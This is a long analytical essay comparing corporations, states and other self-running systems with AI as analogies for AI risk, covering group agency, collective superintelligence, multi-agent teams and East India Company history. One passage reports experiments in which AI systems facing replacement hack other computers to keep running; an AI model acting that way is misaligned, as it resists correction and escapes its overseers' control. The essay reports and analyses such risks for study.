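# Corporations, states, memes and other self-running systems as analogies for AI risk

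## Why AI is said to be unlike earlier technology, and who disagrees

Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of several human creations that run, to some degree, by themselves. Corporations outlive their founders, and markets produce prices that no one person chose. States, religions, scientific fields and some computer programs also keep going, and sometimes grow, as the people who serve them are replaced. Writers have compared machines with such systems since the nineteenth century, and the comparison is now common in the debate about whether advanced AI could do catastrophic harm.

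That debate mostly concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. One camp holds that no earlier technology resembles such systems, so humanity's survival of its past inventions is little reassurance. Another camp answers that people have lived for centuries alongside companies and governments, which are also powerful and have goals of their own.

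### The uniqueness claim

The historian Yuval Noah Harari put the claim plainly at Davos in January 2026: AI "is not just another tool. It is an agent." He said that a person holding a knife decides whether to cut salad or kill someone, whereas AI is a knife that makes the decision itself and can invent new kinds of knives (Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). An agent here means something that chooses actions because they lead to an outcome it favours.

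The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reached a similar view in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. He argued that a technology's danger depends on how powerful it is, how many people can get it and how much it acts by itself. Nuclear bombs are powerful, but the material is hard to obtain and very few people may operate them, whereas anybody can download software. Bengio also argued that superhuman AI would be unlike any earlier technology, because people have never built something smarter than themselves that could build still smarter versions of itself.

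These statements combine four abilities: deciding, acting, copying and improving. A system can have one without the others, so it helps to consider them separately.

Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* defines an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that sets and pursues its own goals, "possibly as subgoals of human-provided goals". A machine can therefore meet the definition without rebelling. For example, a military system ordered to wreck an enemy's computer network may work out that it first needs more data and that the enemy's people are an obstacle. It would then have further goals that nobody gave it but that follow from its orders.

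Builders have more say over whether an AI can act than over its other abilities. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, once proposed that they leave this ability out. LessWrong's *Tool AI* gives his example of Google Maps, which computes a route with complex algorithms and then shows it to the driver instead of driving the car. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that superintelligence could kill everyone, replied with a list of objections. Tools have since proved easy to turn into agents. Bengio pointed to Auto-GPT, a program that turned a chatbot with no goals into a system that pursues them. Bengio also thinks the safest AI would have no agency, which implies that builders can choose whether to include it. Harari's statement that AI is an agent is therefore too broad. It is true of some AI systems, and how many depends on what companies decide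 to build.

The most obvious difference between AI and a person is that AI can be copied. A program that runs on one computer can run on thousands, and Bengio stresses that the copies can then pool what each has learned. Computers can exchange trillions of the numerical settings that hold a model's knowledge, while people share what they know through language at a few bits per second. People can copy any software, but software that copies itself is more worrying. In a World Economic Forum podcast, Bengio described experiments in which AI systems, on learning that a new version will replace them, may hack other computers in order to run there. His tentative explanation is that models learn to imitate people in the first stage of training, and people do not want to die.

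Self-improvement means a system using its abilities to increase those same abilities. If each gain makes the next come faster, the result is an intelligence explosion. *Corporations vs. superintelligences* relies heavily on this possibility. It is an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI material. According to the entry, a superintelligence could rework its own algorithms, think much faster than people and add perfectly coordinated copies of itself whenever it gained more computing power. A project two months ahead of its nearest rival might turn that gap into an overwhelming lead. In the entry, this depends on how much extra intelligence each round of reworking yields, which nobody can work out from first principles.

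Writers who call AI unprecedented still use precedents to show what could go wrong. Harari told the Davos audience about Vortigern, the fifth-century British king who invited Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots and then lost the country to them. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay from the same month, uses the British colonisation of Australia to illustrate what happens to the weaker side when a far more capable society arrives. These writers seem to mean that AI has no precedent among tools, though they seldom spell out that limit, and they find plenty of precedents among agents.

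### Who disagrees

Some sceptics think the claim credits AI with too much. Computational Complexity (2025), a blog on theoretical computer science, accepts that people cannot fully understand what AI systems compute, but says the same is true of programs in general. Rice's theorem rules out any general method for predicting how a program's output will behave from its code, so the post does not treat opacity as a sign of hidden desires. It also argues that goal-seeking behaviour in AI is a property of training, not evidence of independent agency, and that the risks worth worrying about are malicious use and misplaced trust.

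The point about opacity is sound. The point about training is weaker than it appears, because any agent's preferences have to come from somewhere. People's fear of death came from evolution, and they still act on it. Evidence that goal-seeking breaks down outside an AI's training conditions would be a better argument against AI agency, but only experiments can provide it.

Other sceptics think the claim underestimates older systems. In *Emergences*, the inventor and computer scientist Danny Hillis (2019) discusses the fear that AI will become enormously powerful and develop goals that differ from ours. He told a group of scientists and scholars that this has already started to happen with corporations and nation-states. In his account, people build a corporation to serve them, but it ends up not exactly serving its founders, shareholders, employees or customers. It gathers resources and spends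 them on better technology, which helps it gather more resources.

Hillis describes these entities as hybrids of people and technology, and thinks the technology is leaving the people in them less room to use their own judgment. An employee could once decline to apply a company policy that made no sense or was unkind. Once the policy is coded into the machines, the employee cannot solve the customer's problem even if they want to. These hybrids can also develop goals and have effects that nobody chose. Hillis said that nobody at Facebook decided to help conspiracy-theory groups flourish, but the business model led to that result.

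Hillis cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics, to show that no individual can control such an entity. In Hillis's wording, a controller needs as many possible states as the thing it controls, and no chief executive has as many as Google. This is stronger than the law itself, which concerns how steady a regulator can hold an outcome. Suppose D disturbances can strike a system, the regulator has R responses, and under any single response different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The regulator can then at best narrow the outcomes to D/R kinds. With 100 disturbances and 10 responses, at least 10 outcomes remain. Control therefore comes in degrees, and a government that cares about one outcome, such as the lead in petrol, can ignore nearly all of a company's inner complexity.

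Hillis conceded something like this in the discussion afterwards. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who credited the historian David Runciman with the same comparison, objected that people became healthier and safer on average after these superhuman entities appeared, and that a corporation's goals need not clash with theirs. Hillis answered that people have some power over corporate goals, but that technology may be shifting the balance of power towards the organisations.

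Harari had a different answer to the corporate comparison. The law in many countries treats corporations as persons, and New Zealand and India have extended the same status to rivers and to certain gods. Harari argued that this personhood is a legal fiction because executives, shareholders or trustees make the decisions, whereas an AI could manage the bank account, file the lawsuit and run the company without such people. Hillis disagrees with Harari here, since he denies that any of those people are in control. Both could be partly right, because a corporation may do things that none of its members chose even though people carry out every step. Bengio calls corporations a special kind of artificial intelligence, but says AI could be worse because it could be smarter than the largest company and could run without humans to perform its actions.

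The comparison is far older than the computer. Thomas Hobbes described the state as an artificial man in 1651. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, the botanist Asa Gray was perhaps the first to compare the evolution of technology to that of living things in print, in 1860. Three years later, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, Samuel Butler argued that people were creating their own successors by giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would do for machines what intellect had done for humans. Butler saw an obstacle in the machines' need for people to feed, repair and above all reproduce them, which left each side dependent on the other. Butler used the idea again in the novel *Erewhon* (1872). In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, read the novel as a set of incisive figures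 of speech. Wiener also made the reverse comparison, calling armies, bureaus and corporations "machines of flesh and blood" when they use people as cogs and levers, and argued that handing decisions to them is as dangerous as handing decisions to machines of metal. Wiener thought the danger of the machine lay in what people would make of it, which is close to the view of the Computational Complexity blog about seventy years later.

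### Four uses of one comparison

People who agree that corporations resemble AI go on to draw quite different conclusions.

Some writers use the similarity between corporations and AI to reassure, and others use it to warn. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* calls corporations sociopaths that have done great damage, but also a great force for good, and offers them as a reason to expect that life with sentient machines will be nothing like the films. Bengio argues that society wants useful products without harm but can only specify profit within the law, so companies find loopholes and lobby to change the law. More powerful companies are likely to find more loopholes, which is a bad sign for an AI more powerful than any company.

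Hillis uses the analogy to redirect concern. He accepts that superintelligent AI might take over some day, but says "we have a real example now" and suggests working out how to control that first. The science-fiction writers Charles Stross and Ted Chiang have made related arguments. A fourth use is to learn methods of control. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* raises the question of whether all the ways people control groups work by limiting how well the group thinks, or whether some still work as the group gets smarter. Methods that limit thinking would be poorly suited to AI, since people build AI to think.

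Arbital rejects both the reassuring and the redirecting use of the analogy. It argues that inferring AI is harmless because it has a precedent is invalid, and that insisting corporations are the real danger, without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or improbable, derails the discussion. The first objection seems right, but the second is too harsh. Redirecting concern is an argument about priorities, which depends on the size of each problem and how much good another year of effort would do. Someone could think AI is very dangerous and still conclude that the year is better spent on corporations, whether or not the two are alike.

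### When an analogy counts as evidence

An analogy is strong when the thing that produced the result in the old case is also at work in the new one. Other resemblances add nothing, however many there are. If a frost kills a gardener's tomatoes, the gardener has good reason to expect the next frost to kill the peppers too, because freezing damages the tissue of both plants in the same way. The fact that both bear red fruit is no reason to expect this, since holly has red berries and survives outside all winter.

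The gardener may also have used fleece to save last year's tomatoes from a light frost. This is some evidence that fleece will protect peppers from a light frost, but very little evidence about whether it will protect them on a night at minus fifteen.

Bengio describes a mechanism that corporations and AI do appear to share. People cannot specify what they want, so they set a measurable target in its place, and the system pursues the target. The word "superintelligence" is a weaker basis for comparison. Arbital warns that the slogan "corporations are superintelligences" invites readers to apply everything they associate with the word to corporations, where much of it does not fit. Companies and states have so far been kept within bounds at their present level of ability, which is reassuring about AI only if the same restraints would work on more capable systems.

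### Terms and questions for comparing cases

An optimisation process is anything that reliably pushes the world toward some result, even if it has no mind and is not an agent. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann describe civilisation as one such process. In their account, it is vastly more intelligent than any individual and tends to grow in certain directions, as a plant does, but does not want anything.

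Alignment is the fit between what a system pursues and what people want. A World Economic Forum profile of Bengio (2026) describes it more narrowly as "how to make sure the AIs will behave according to our instructions". Following instructions is not enough, because a company can follow its instructions exactly and still do what nobody wanted.

A replicator is something that leaves copies of itself, and the copies vary in ways that affect how many further copies each one leaves. Genes are the standard example. Replicators don't need intentions, and the variants that copy best become common whether or not they benefit anyone.

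With these terms in hand, the same five questions apply to a corporation, a state, a market, an idea or a piece of software:

1. Does it pursue a goal of its own, as an agent does, or does it only tend toward some result?
2. Does it run without anyone directing it?
3. Does it copy itself, or do people have to make the copies?
4. Does it improve itself, and if so, how fast?
5. What has limited or stopped it?

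The first four questions correspond roughly to the abilities in the uniqueness claim, and the answers often differ for the same system. An influenza virus, for example, copies itself and changes every year without having a goal, while a chess program can play to win without ever copying itself. The fifth question matters most for reassurance and for finding methods of control. Every organisation has human parts, the people whose work and consent it needs to act, and they can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. If that is what has restrained an organisation, a system without such people will lack that restraint.

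## Is a corporation a superhuman agent?

People who call corporations superintelligent are claiming both that a company is an agent in its own right and that it can outthink any person. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a committee that reasons poorly may still be an agent, while a library contains more knowledge than any scholar but makes no decisions.

### Whether a company has beliefs and goals

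*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent has states that represent how things are, which serve as beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as goals. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. A brewery seems to meet all three conditions because it has a forecast of next summer's sales, a profit target, and a purchasing department that orders barley accordingly.

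Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, reached the same conclusion from computer science. A corporation solves problems and decides how to achieve its goals, so it fits the definition of an intelligent agent in the field's leading textbook. That definition is broad, however, and covers anything that takes in information from its environment and acts on it, including a robot floor cleaner.

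List argues that we have reason to take a sentence like "Microsoft intends to raise profits" literally, rather than as shorthand for what Microsoft's managers or shareholders intend. Economists predict what firms will do by treating them as rational agents, and some theories of international relations treat states the same way. If the best explanation of a thing's behaviour requires it to have some property, that is a provisional reason to believe it does, just as physicists believe in electromagnetic fields because their explanations depend on them. The argument does not make every group an agent. Workers on strike act together, but their individual aims are enough to explain the strike.

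How much this proves depends on whether explanations in terms of individuals fail, and sometimes they work better than explanations in terms of the company. List suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does. But Arbital points out that an executive may pass up a profitable move for fear of personal legal liability, which the company's goals alone cannot explain. Profit is therefore a good guide to much, but not all, of what companies do.

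### When a group disagrees with its members

A result about voting gives the idea of group agency firmer support. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, begin with a court of three judges. Let P be the proposition that a valid contract existed, and Q the proposition that the defendant's behaviour breached it. The law makes the defendant liable only if both are true. The judges vote like this:

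| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

In the discursive dilemma, a majority of judges accepts P, a majority accepts Q, and a majority rejects "P and Q", so the majority's views are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. The defendant goes free if the court votes directly on the conclusion, but is liable if it votes on P and Q separately and draws the conclusion from the results. The votes alone cannot settle which of these is the court's view.

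In List and Pettit's other example, three people own the company they work for and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that this is worth doing only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. Each doubts a different condition, so all three vote against the sacrifice, but each condition still has a majority of two to one. If they vote on the conditions instead and follow the results, the company buys the guard even though all three think that is the wrong decision.

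A cleverer voting rule would not help, because List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet three modest conditions and always give the group a rational set of views. The rule must work for any combination of rational individual views, give no member special weight, and treat every proposition in the same way. A set of views is rational here if it includes either every proposition or its negation, contains no contradictions, and includes everything that follows from it.

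The court example shows why this is impossible for three voters. Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both". A rule that uses only the number of votes and treats propositions alike must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three. Either result is contradictory. The three propositions can't all be true, and a court that rejects "not both" has to accept "P and Q" even though it has rejected P.

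Real groups cope by giving up one of the demands. They can vote only on the premises and let the conclusion follow, or talk until their views line up along a single left-to-right scale. They can require a large majority, though this leaves some questions open. With three propositions to settle, more than two-thirds of the members must support a proposition before the group can adopt it without risking inconsistency. Groups can also give someone the authority to decide. List and Pettit think that many corporate bodies implicitly give their directors this authority unless shareholders revolt.

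How a company keeps its judgments consistent affects how far it is an agent separate from its members. A board that votes on each premise and derives the conclusion can commit the company to a position that no director holds. A founder who decides everything also keeps the company consistent, but the company's judgments are then the founder's own. A company's size and wealth do not settle whether it is a separate agent. The theorem covers only judgments, so the claim that a company wants something still rests on the argument from explanation.

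Not all philosophers accept that groups can be agents. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) calls List's account of group agency the most systematic recent one, but also describes a sceptical position from the 1960s that a collective can have only the summed agency of its members. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who explains joint action by how individuals align their intentions.

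### Artificial intelligence with people as hardware

List notes that agency can run on biological hardware, as in animals, or electronic hardware, as in robots. He sees a group agent as a special case of AI in which the hardware is social. Group agents and electronic AI systems both take in information from many sources, and must combine it into something consistent and revise it when the world changes.

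The parallel matters in practice for assigning responsibility. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts held nobody responsible in proportion to the harm. List calls this a responsibility gap and expects similar gaps when an AI system does damage even though its makers and operators took reasonable care. He thinks the company itself could bear some of the responsibility, and so could the AI system under certain conditions.

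List also says the parallel fails in how companies and AI systems depend on people. What people in a company think and do makes up what the company thinks and does, even if the relation is as complicated as it is in the court. The designers of an AI system only cause it to exist, as parents do a child, and once it is running it may need little or no human input. A company is always made of people, which also limits how well it can think.

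### Three ways to be superintelligent

*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group guide, summarises the three kinds of superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in his 2014 book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is best at tasks they can split up and do in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, just as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

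Companies come closest to the collective kind of superintelligence, according to AISafety.info, a website of introductory answers about AI risk. A company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of employees can write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have found general relativity where Einstein did. Even the collective label overstates what companies can do, because Bostrom's definition, reproduced on the EA Forum, requires a system to vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains, and existing companies are among those current systems.

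Bostrom also thought that any of the three kinds of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. A company without superhuman speed or quality of thought may still build a machine with both, which is roughly what the leading AI companies are trying to do.

In Arbital's comparison, whether a corporation can far outperform its best employee depends on whether people can divide the task. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single Boeing engineer could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at the board game Go in 2010, it would not have played much better than the strongest player on its staff, and it would have lost to the world champion. According to Arbital, corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and companies are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee.

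Arbital's other example is a 1999 game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who chose each move by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. This supports Arbital's point that a crowd does not automatically play better than the best individual. But Kasparov wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game, so the crowd must have played far above the level of its typical voter. The crowd also had to choose by plurality vote, which few companies would do with an important decision.

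Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* sets a stricter test. An agent is efficient, relative to humanity, if nobody can predict which way its estimates will be wrong or think of a better strategy for reaching its goals. Prices of heavily traded shares come close to meeting the first condition, since nobody can reliably predict a ten per cent change over the next month. Companies meet neither condition. A company's share price often jumps when the company fires its chief executive, because many traders had known for years that keeping that person was a mistake.

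A commenter on the same page replied that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on efficiency. The safety problem concerns systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and it remains the same kind of problem when they become smarter in every way. This seems right. The test shows that companies are not superintelligent, but a system can fail it and still be powerful enough to need controlling. The commenter added that people reason better about AI when they picture an idealised corporation rather than an idealised human.

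### A team that keeps its best idea

People can split up the design of an aircraft, but having a good idea is much harder to split up. A group can still ask everyone for an idea and keep the best one. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, built a toy model to see how much this helps. Each person's idea gets a random quality score. The scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on 100, and its standard deviation of 20 puts about two-thirds of ideas between 80 and 120. The team's result is its highest score.

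Miles simulated the model and reported average results of about 107 for two people, 125 for a hundred and 135 for a thousand, but his settings give higher figures.

Two people are the easiest case to check. The better of two ideas equals their average plus half the gap between them. That average is 100 over many pairs. The difference between two independent draws has a standard deviation of 20 × √2, or about 28.3, and the average gap is √(2/π) times that, or about 22.6. Half of this is 11.3, so the better idea from each pair should average about 111.

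For larger teams, let F(x) be the chance that one idea is no better than x. The chance that all N ideas are no better than x is then F(x) multiplied by itself N times, as Grossmann (2022), in *Distribution of the maximum of random variables*, derives. A computer can work out the average best idea from this. The answer always has the form

average best idea = 100 + 20 × a(N),

where a(N) is the average highest value among N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Grossmann gives 3.2414 for a thousand draws. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, who apply the same mathematics to AI agents, give exact values for several smaller numbers.

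| People | a(N) | Average best idea | Miles's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.564 | 111 | 107 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 131 | |
| 100 | 2.508 | 150 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 3.241 | 165 | 135 |
| 8 billion | about 6.40 | 228 | |

The last row uses an approximation by the statistician Gunnar Blom, which Wang and colleagues also give. In it, a(N) is approximately the value below which a fraction (N − 0.375)/(N + 0.25) of draws from a standard normal distribution fall. A standard deviation of about 11 would roughly produce the averages that Miles quotes.

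The correction makes companies look better than Miles suggested, since a hundred people have ideas 50 per cent better than one person's, rather than 25 per cent. His main conclusion still holds, because the returns shrink quickly. Going from one person to a hundred adds 50 points, and the next 900 people add only 15. For large teams, a(N) grows very slowly, roughly as the square root of 2 ln N. Even the whole of humanity, eight million times larger than the team of a thousand, would add only another 63 points, and its best idea would still be one that a single person had.

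The model assumes that people's ideas are independent, but in practice colleagues went to the same universities and read the same reports. If the quality of any two ideas has a correlation of r because all the ideas share a common component, choosing the best exploits only the part that differs, and the gain is multiplied by √(1 − r). The forecasting errors of people in a crowd typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). If ideas behave like forecasts, a correlation of 0.2 lowers the average quality of the best idea among a hundred people from 150 to about 145, a fairly small drop.

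The model also assumes that the team recognises its best idea, which it may fail to do. Miles gives the example of move 37, played by the program AlphaGo in the second game of its 2016 Go match against the champion Lee Sedol. An expert commentator took the move for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. If an employee of a Go-playing company had suggested it, the managers would almost certainly have turned it down. Judging an idea is often easier than having it, but it may still be difficult. Anyone can see that a rocket design was bad once the rocket has exploded, but spotting the flaw in the drawings takes much the same skill as designing a rocket that works.

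The normal curve is a third assumption, and the figure for eight billion people depends on it most. When Wang and colleagues fitted normal curves to the scores of real AI agents, the curves usually predicted a higher best-of-100 score than any agent achieved, partly because some tasks have a maximum score. No data exist for a one-in-eight-billion idea, so the figure of 228 comes from the formula alone.

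### Throughput and latency

A system can be fast in two ways. It can have high throughput, which means it finishes a lot of work in a given time, or low latency, which means it finishes a single item quickly. A container ship moves a lot of cargo but takes a long time to deliver it, while a motorcycle courier carries little but delivers it quickly.

A company cannot react faster than the people who carry out its response. An insurer that hires a thousand clerks can process a thousand claims in the time one clerk takes to process one, but a customer with a single claim waits just as long as before. If the claim has to go to a clerk, then a lawyer, then a manager, the reply takes at least as long as the three take in total. Hiring more people does not shorten that chain, and often lengthens it.

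Most work includes some steps that people can divide among themselves and others that must be done in order. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the most that adding workers can speed up such work. If a fraction p of a job can be divided among N workers, they can finish it at most 1/((1 − p) + p/N) times as fast as one worker. When nine-tenths of a job can be divided, a hundred workers can finish it about nine times as fast as one, and no number of workers can finish it more than ten times as fast.

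A company can seem to react quickly if it planned its response beforehand. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain. An employee can step in at once, but only as fast as one person can act. Target as an organisation acted earlier, by setting up the procedures that put the employee there, which may have taken months or years. A company can also let software react for it, but the speed then comes from the software, and a company that hands most of its decisions to software is a different kind of system.

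Miles thinks companies are controllable in large part because they are slow, since even governments sometimes move fast enough to deal with them. Software has no such built-in limit. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom estimates that digital components can run ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. These figures describe hardware, and a program that needs a billion steps for a thought loses much of the advantage, but they suggest that a machine's latency could fall far below a person's.

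### Teams of AI agents in 2026

Developers now run teams of AI agents, some with a hundred or more members, so researchers can test which of the limits on companies also apply to these teams.

Adding more AI agents does bring diminishing returns. Wang and colleagues gave 12 long tasks, including formal proofs and code for graphics chips, to agents running on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model. Most of the agents worked for twelve hours, and a program scored the attempts, so the best one was easy to pick out. When agents worked alone, running 50 of them produced between 81 and 100 per cent of the improvement that running 100 produced. This fits the flattening curve in Miles's model.

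Agents that could read and post on a shared forum did much better. On a task to complete a large mathematical proof, the best of a hundred solitary agents scored 19 out of 100 on average, and the best of ten teams of ten scored about 55. On one of the chip-programming tasks, an average team of ten beat the best of a hundred solitary agents, which it could not have done by only keeping its best member's idea. So the ceiling in Miles's model comes from picking among finished ideas, and it does not apply to a group whose members build on each other's work. People in companies also build on each other's work, so the model underrates companies too.

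Wang and colleagues also ran single teams of up to 100 agents on four of the tasks, and on all four the score fell when the team grew from 64 to 100. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of a hundred by 8 to 30 per cent. The likely reason is that agents in a large team copy each other and settle on a single approach. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. The evidence on the largest teams is thin, however, because each was run only once or twice. Their forum also listed only unread posts and the newest hundred, which may have made it harder to use.

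Lack of independence is a much bigger problem for AI agents than for people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared the forecasts of three models from different companies (GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini) on 568 questions, and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. With that correlation, the formula above gives about 124 for a team of a hundred, down from 150. For eight billion such agents it gives about 161, which is lower than the result for a thousand independent people. GPT-4o at least is now old, but newer models may be no more varied. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more correlated errors, even after allowing for who made them and how they were built. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate, from a small pilot, how many members of a team contribute independent evidence.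 In some cases that number reaches a limit, after which adding agents achieves nothing.

AI teams also have trouble recognising their best idea. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 13 models in teams of up to 30. On tasks where one right answer is enough, the chance that at least one agent had it rose by 5 to 20 percentage points as the team grew, but a vote among the agents captured almost none of this gain. Averaging the agents' answers did little to improve rough numerical estimates either, because agents running on the same model shared most of their error. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) found that teams did 6 to 41 per cent worse than they should have even when told which member was the expert. The agents compromised when they should have deferred to the expert, and larger teams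 compromised more. A program that scores every attempt removes the difficulty of recognising the best one, which helps explain why the results of Wang and colleagues look so much better. Companies have no such program for many of their decisions, such as whether to enter a new market.

Teams of AI agents also do better than a single agent on some tasks and worse on others, as with airliners and Go. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, giving both the same computing budget. Teams did up to 81 per cent better on financial analysis, which agents can divide among themselves. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent.

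The two studies found different effects of adding a manager. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, an agent that coordinated the others and checked their work stopped many errors from spreading. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a team with a manager did worse than agents working alone on all three tasks they report, because workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. Plausibly, a manager helps by checking work, and only holds the team back when a program already does the checking.

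More agents can sometimes make up for lower quality. Wang and colleagues compared their small model with GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger one, at equal cost. On the proof task, a single GPT-5.6-sol agent beat a team of ten small ones. But eight such teams could run for the price of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, and the best of the eight teams scored 52, against 48 for the GPT-5.6-sol agents. The small-model teams won on four of the eight tasks compared. This is a smaller contrast than Einstein against ten thousand average physicists, but on work that a program can score, the line between collective and quality superintelligence depends partly on price.

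Evidence about reaction speed is harder to find. Wang and colleagues measured what their teams produced in half a day, not how quickly they responded to a surprise. AI teams do have delays. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) lists the time agents spend communicating, and stragglers, the slow members that hold up the rest. Like a company, a team of agents therefore cannot respond faster than the slowest member whose answer it needs, but none of its members has to be human. If a person has to approve each step, that person becomes the slowest member and sets the pace for the whole team.

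## What corporations do when profit and the public interest conflict

The science-fiction writer Charles Stross has used corporations' long record to predict how AI will behave. In a December 2017 talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, he described corporations as "very old, very slow AIs" that appeared sometime between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain began to let anyone register a company for a fee.

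Stross started from the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can improve itself but can't change its goal, so it tries to turn all the metal in the solar system into paperclips, even if this harms people. Stross argued that companies are similar. A brewery and a life insurer have different official goals, but either will go bust or be taken over by a larger company if it makes no money, so both pursue money. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, which means that agents with different final goals tend to need the same things to reach them. A company usually makes money by doing its official job, but sometimes it can make more by getting the law changed.

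Stross credited regulation with making cars much safer. Cars in the 1950s did not come with seat belts as standard, and even in the 1970s they had no crumple zones. But he described two ways regulation fails. One is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator, often because the only people who understand the industry well enough to regulate it have worked in it. The other is regulatory lag, as when the European Union made websites warn visitors about cookies in 2011, by which time many sites could track people without them. Stross expected the law to do even worse against AI that changes faster than courts and parliaments can act.

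The argument about speed is good, and it doesn't depend on companies being paperclip maximisers. Stross said they are not quite that, because they have several aims at once, including those of whoever is currently in charge. He also said he saw little sign of self-directed AI arriving soon, which now looks wrong.

His talk covered a lot of history quickly, so it helps to look at two companies in more detail. The history of the East India Company shows whether the body that creates a corporation can shut it down, and Exxon's shows whether a corporation changes its behavior when its own scientists warn of a harm.

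### Switching off the East India Company

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company on 31 December 1600, giving a group of London merchants a monopoly on English trade with Asia for fifteen years. The Crown could therefore have stopped the Company by not renewing the charter. James I gave up most of that power in 1609, when he renewed the charter indefinitely, to end only if the trade lost money for three years in a row.

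For a century and a half the East India Company mostly traded, and kept soldiers to guard its trading posts. In 1756 the nawab (ruler) of Bengal captured its settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook Calcutta for the Company, and on 23 June 1757 he defeated the nawab at Plassey with about 3,100 men against roughly 50,000. Clive had largely won the battle beforehand by promising the throne to one of the nawab's generals, who held his troops back. Bengali bankers also disliked the nawab, and according to a book review from the Lowy Institute, they paid the Company more than £4 million to remove him.

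In 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam transferred the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa to the East India Company (Dalrymple, *The East India Company*, 2015). The Company could now pay soldiers with tax money and use them to conquer more taxpayers. According to Open Magazine's *The First Predator*, 250 clerks and 20,000 Indian soldiers were ruling Bengal within a few years, and by 1803 the Company's army had 260,000 men. The Lowy Institute puts the 1803 figure at nearly 200,000, which was still twice the size of the British army.

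Drought ruined Bengal's harvests in 1769, and estimates of the deaths in the famine that followed range from about one million to ten million. The Company went on collecting taxes. Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal in 1772, believed that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, yet he reported that net tax collections were higher in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine, because officials had kept them up by force. Meanwhile, the Company's dividend rose to 12.5 per cent. Taxing Bengal through the famine harmed the Company as well as the inhabitants, because farmers who died could no longer pay tax.

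By 1772 the East India Company had high military costs and warehouses full of unsold tea, and it could not pay its debts. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the next year and attached conditions in the Regulating Act. Parliament also let the Company ship its surplus tea straight to the American colonies, where protesters threw 342 chests of it into Boston harbour.

Over the following century, Parliament took the Company apart in stages:

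| Year | What the Company lost | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Dividends above 6 per cent until it repaid the loan; its officials' freedom to accept presents | Its trade monopoly and the government of its territories |
| 1784 | The final say on political and military matters, which went to a government Board of Control | Its monopoly and most appointments in India |
| 1813 | Its monopoly on trade with India, except in tea | Its monopoly on trade with China, and the administration of India |
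| 1833 | All its remaining trade | The administration of India, and a guaranteed dividend |
| 1858 | India and the army | The dividend |
| 1874 | Its legal existence | Nothing |

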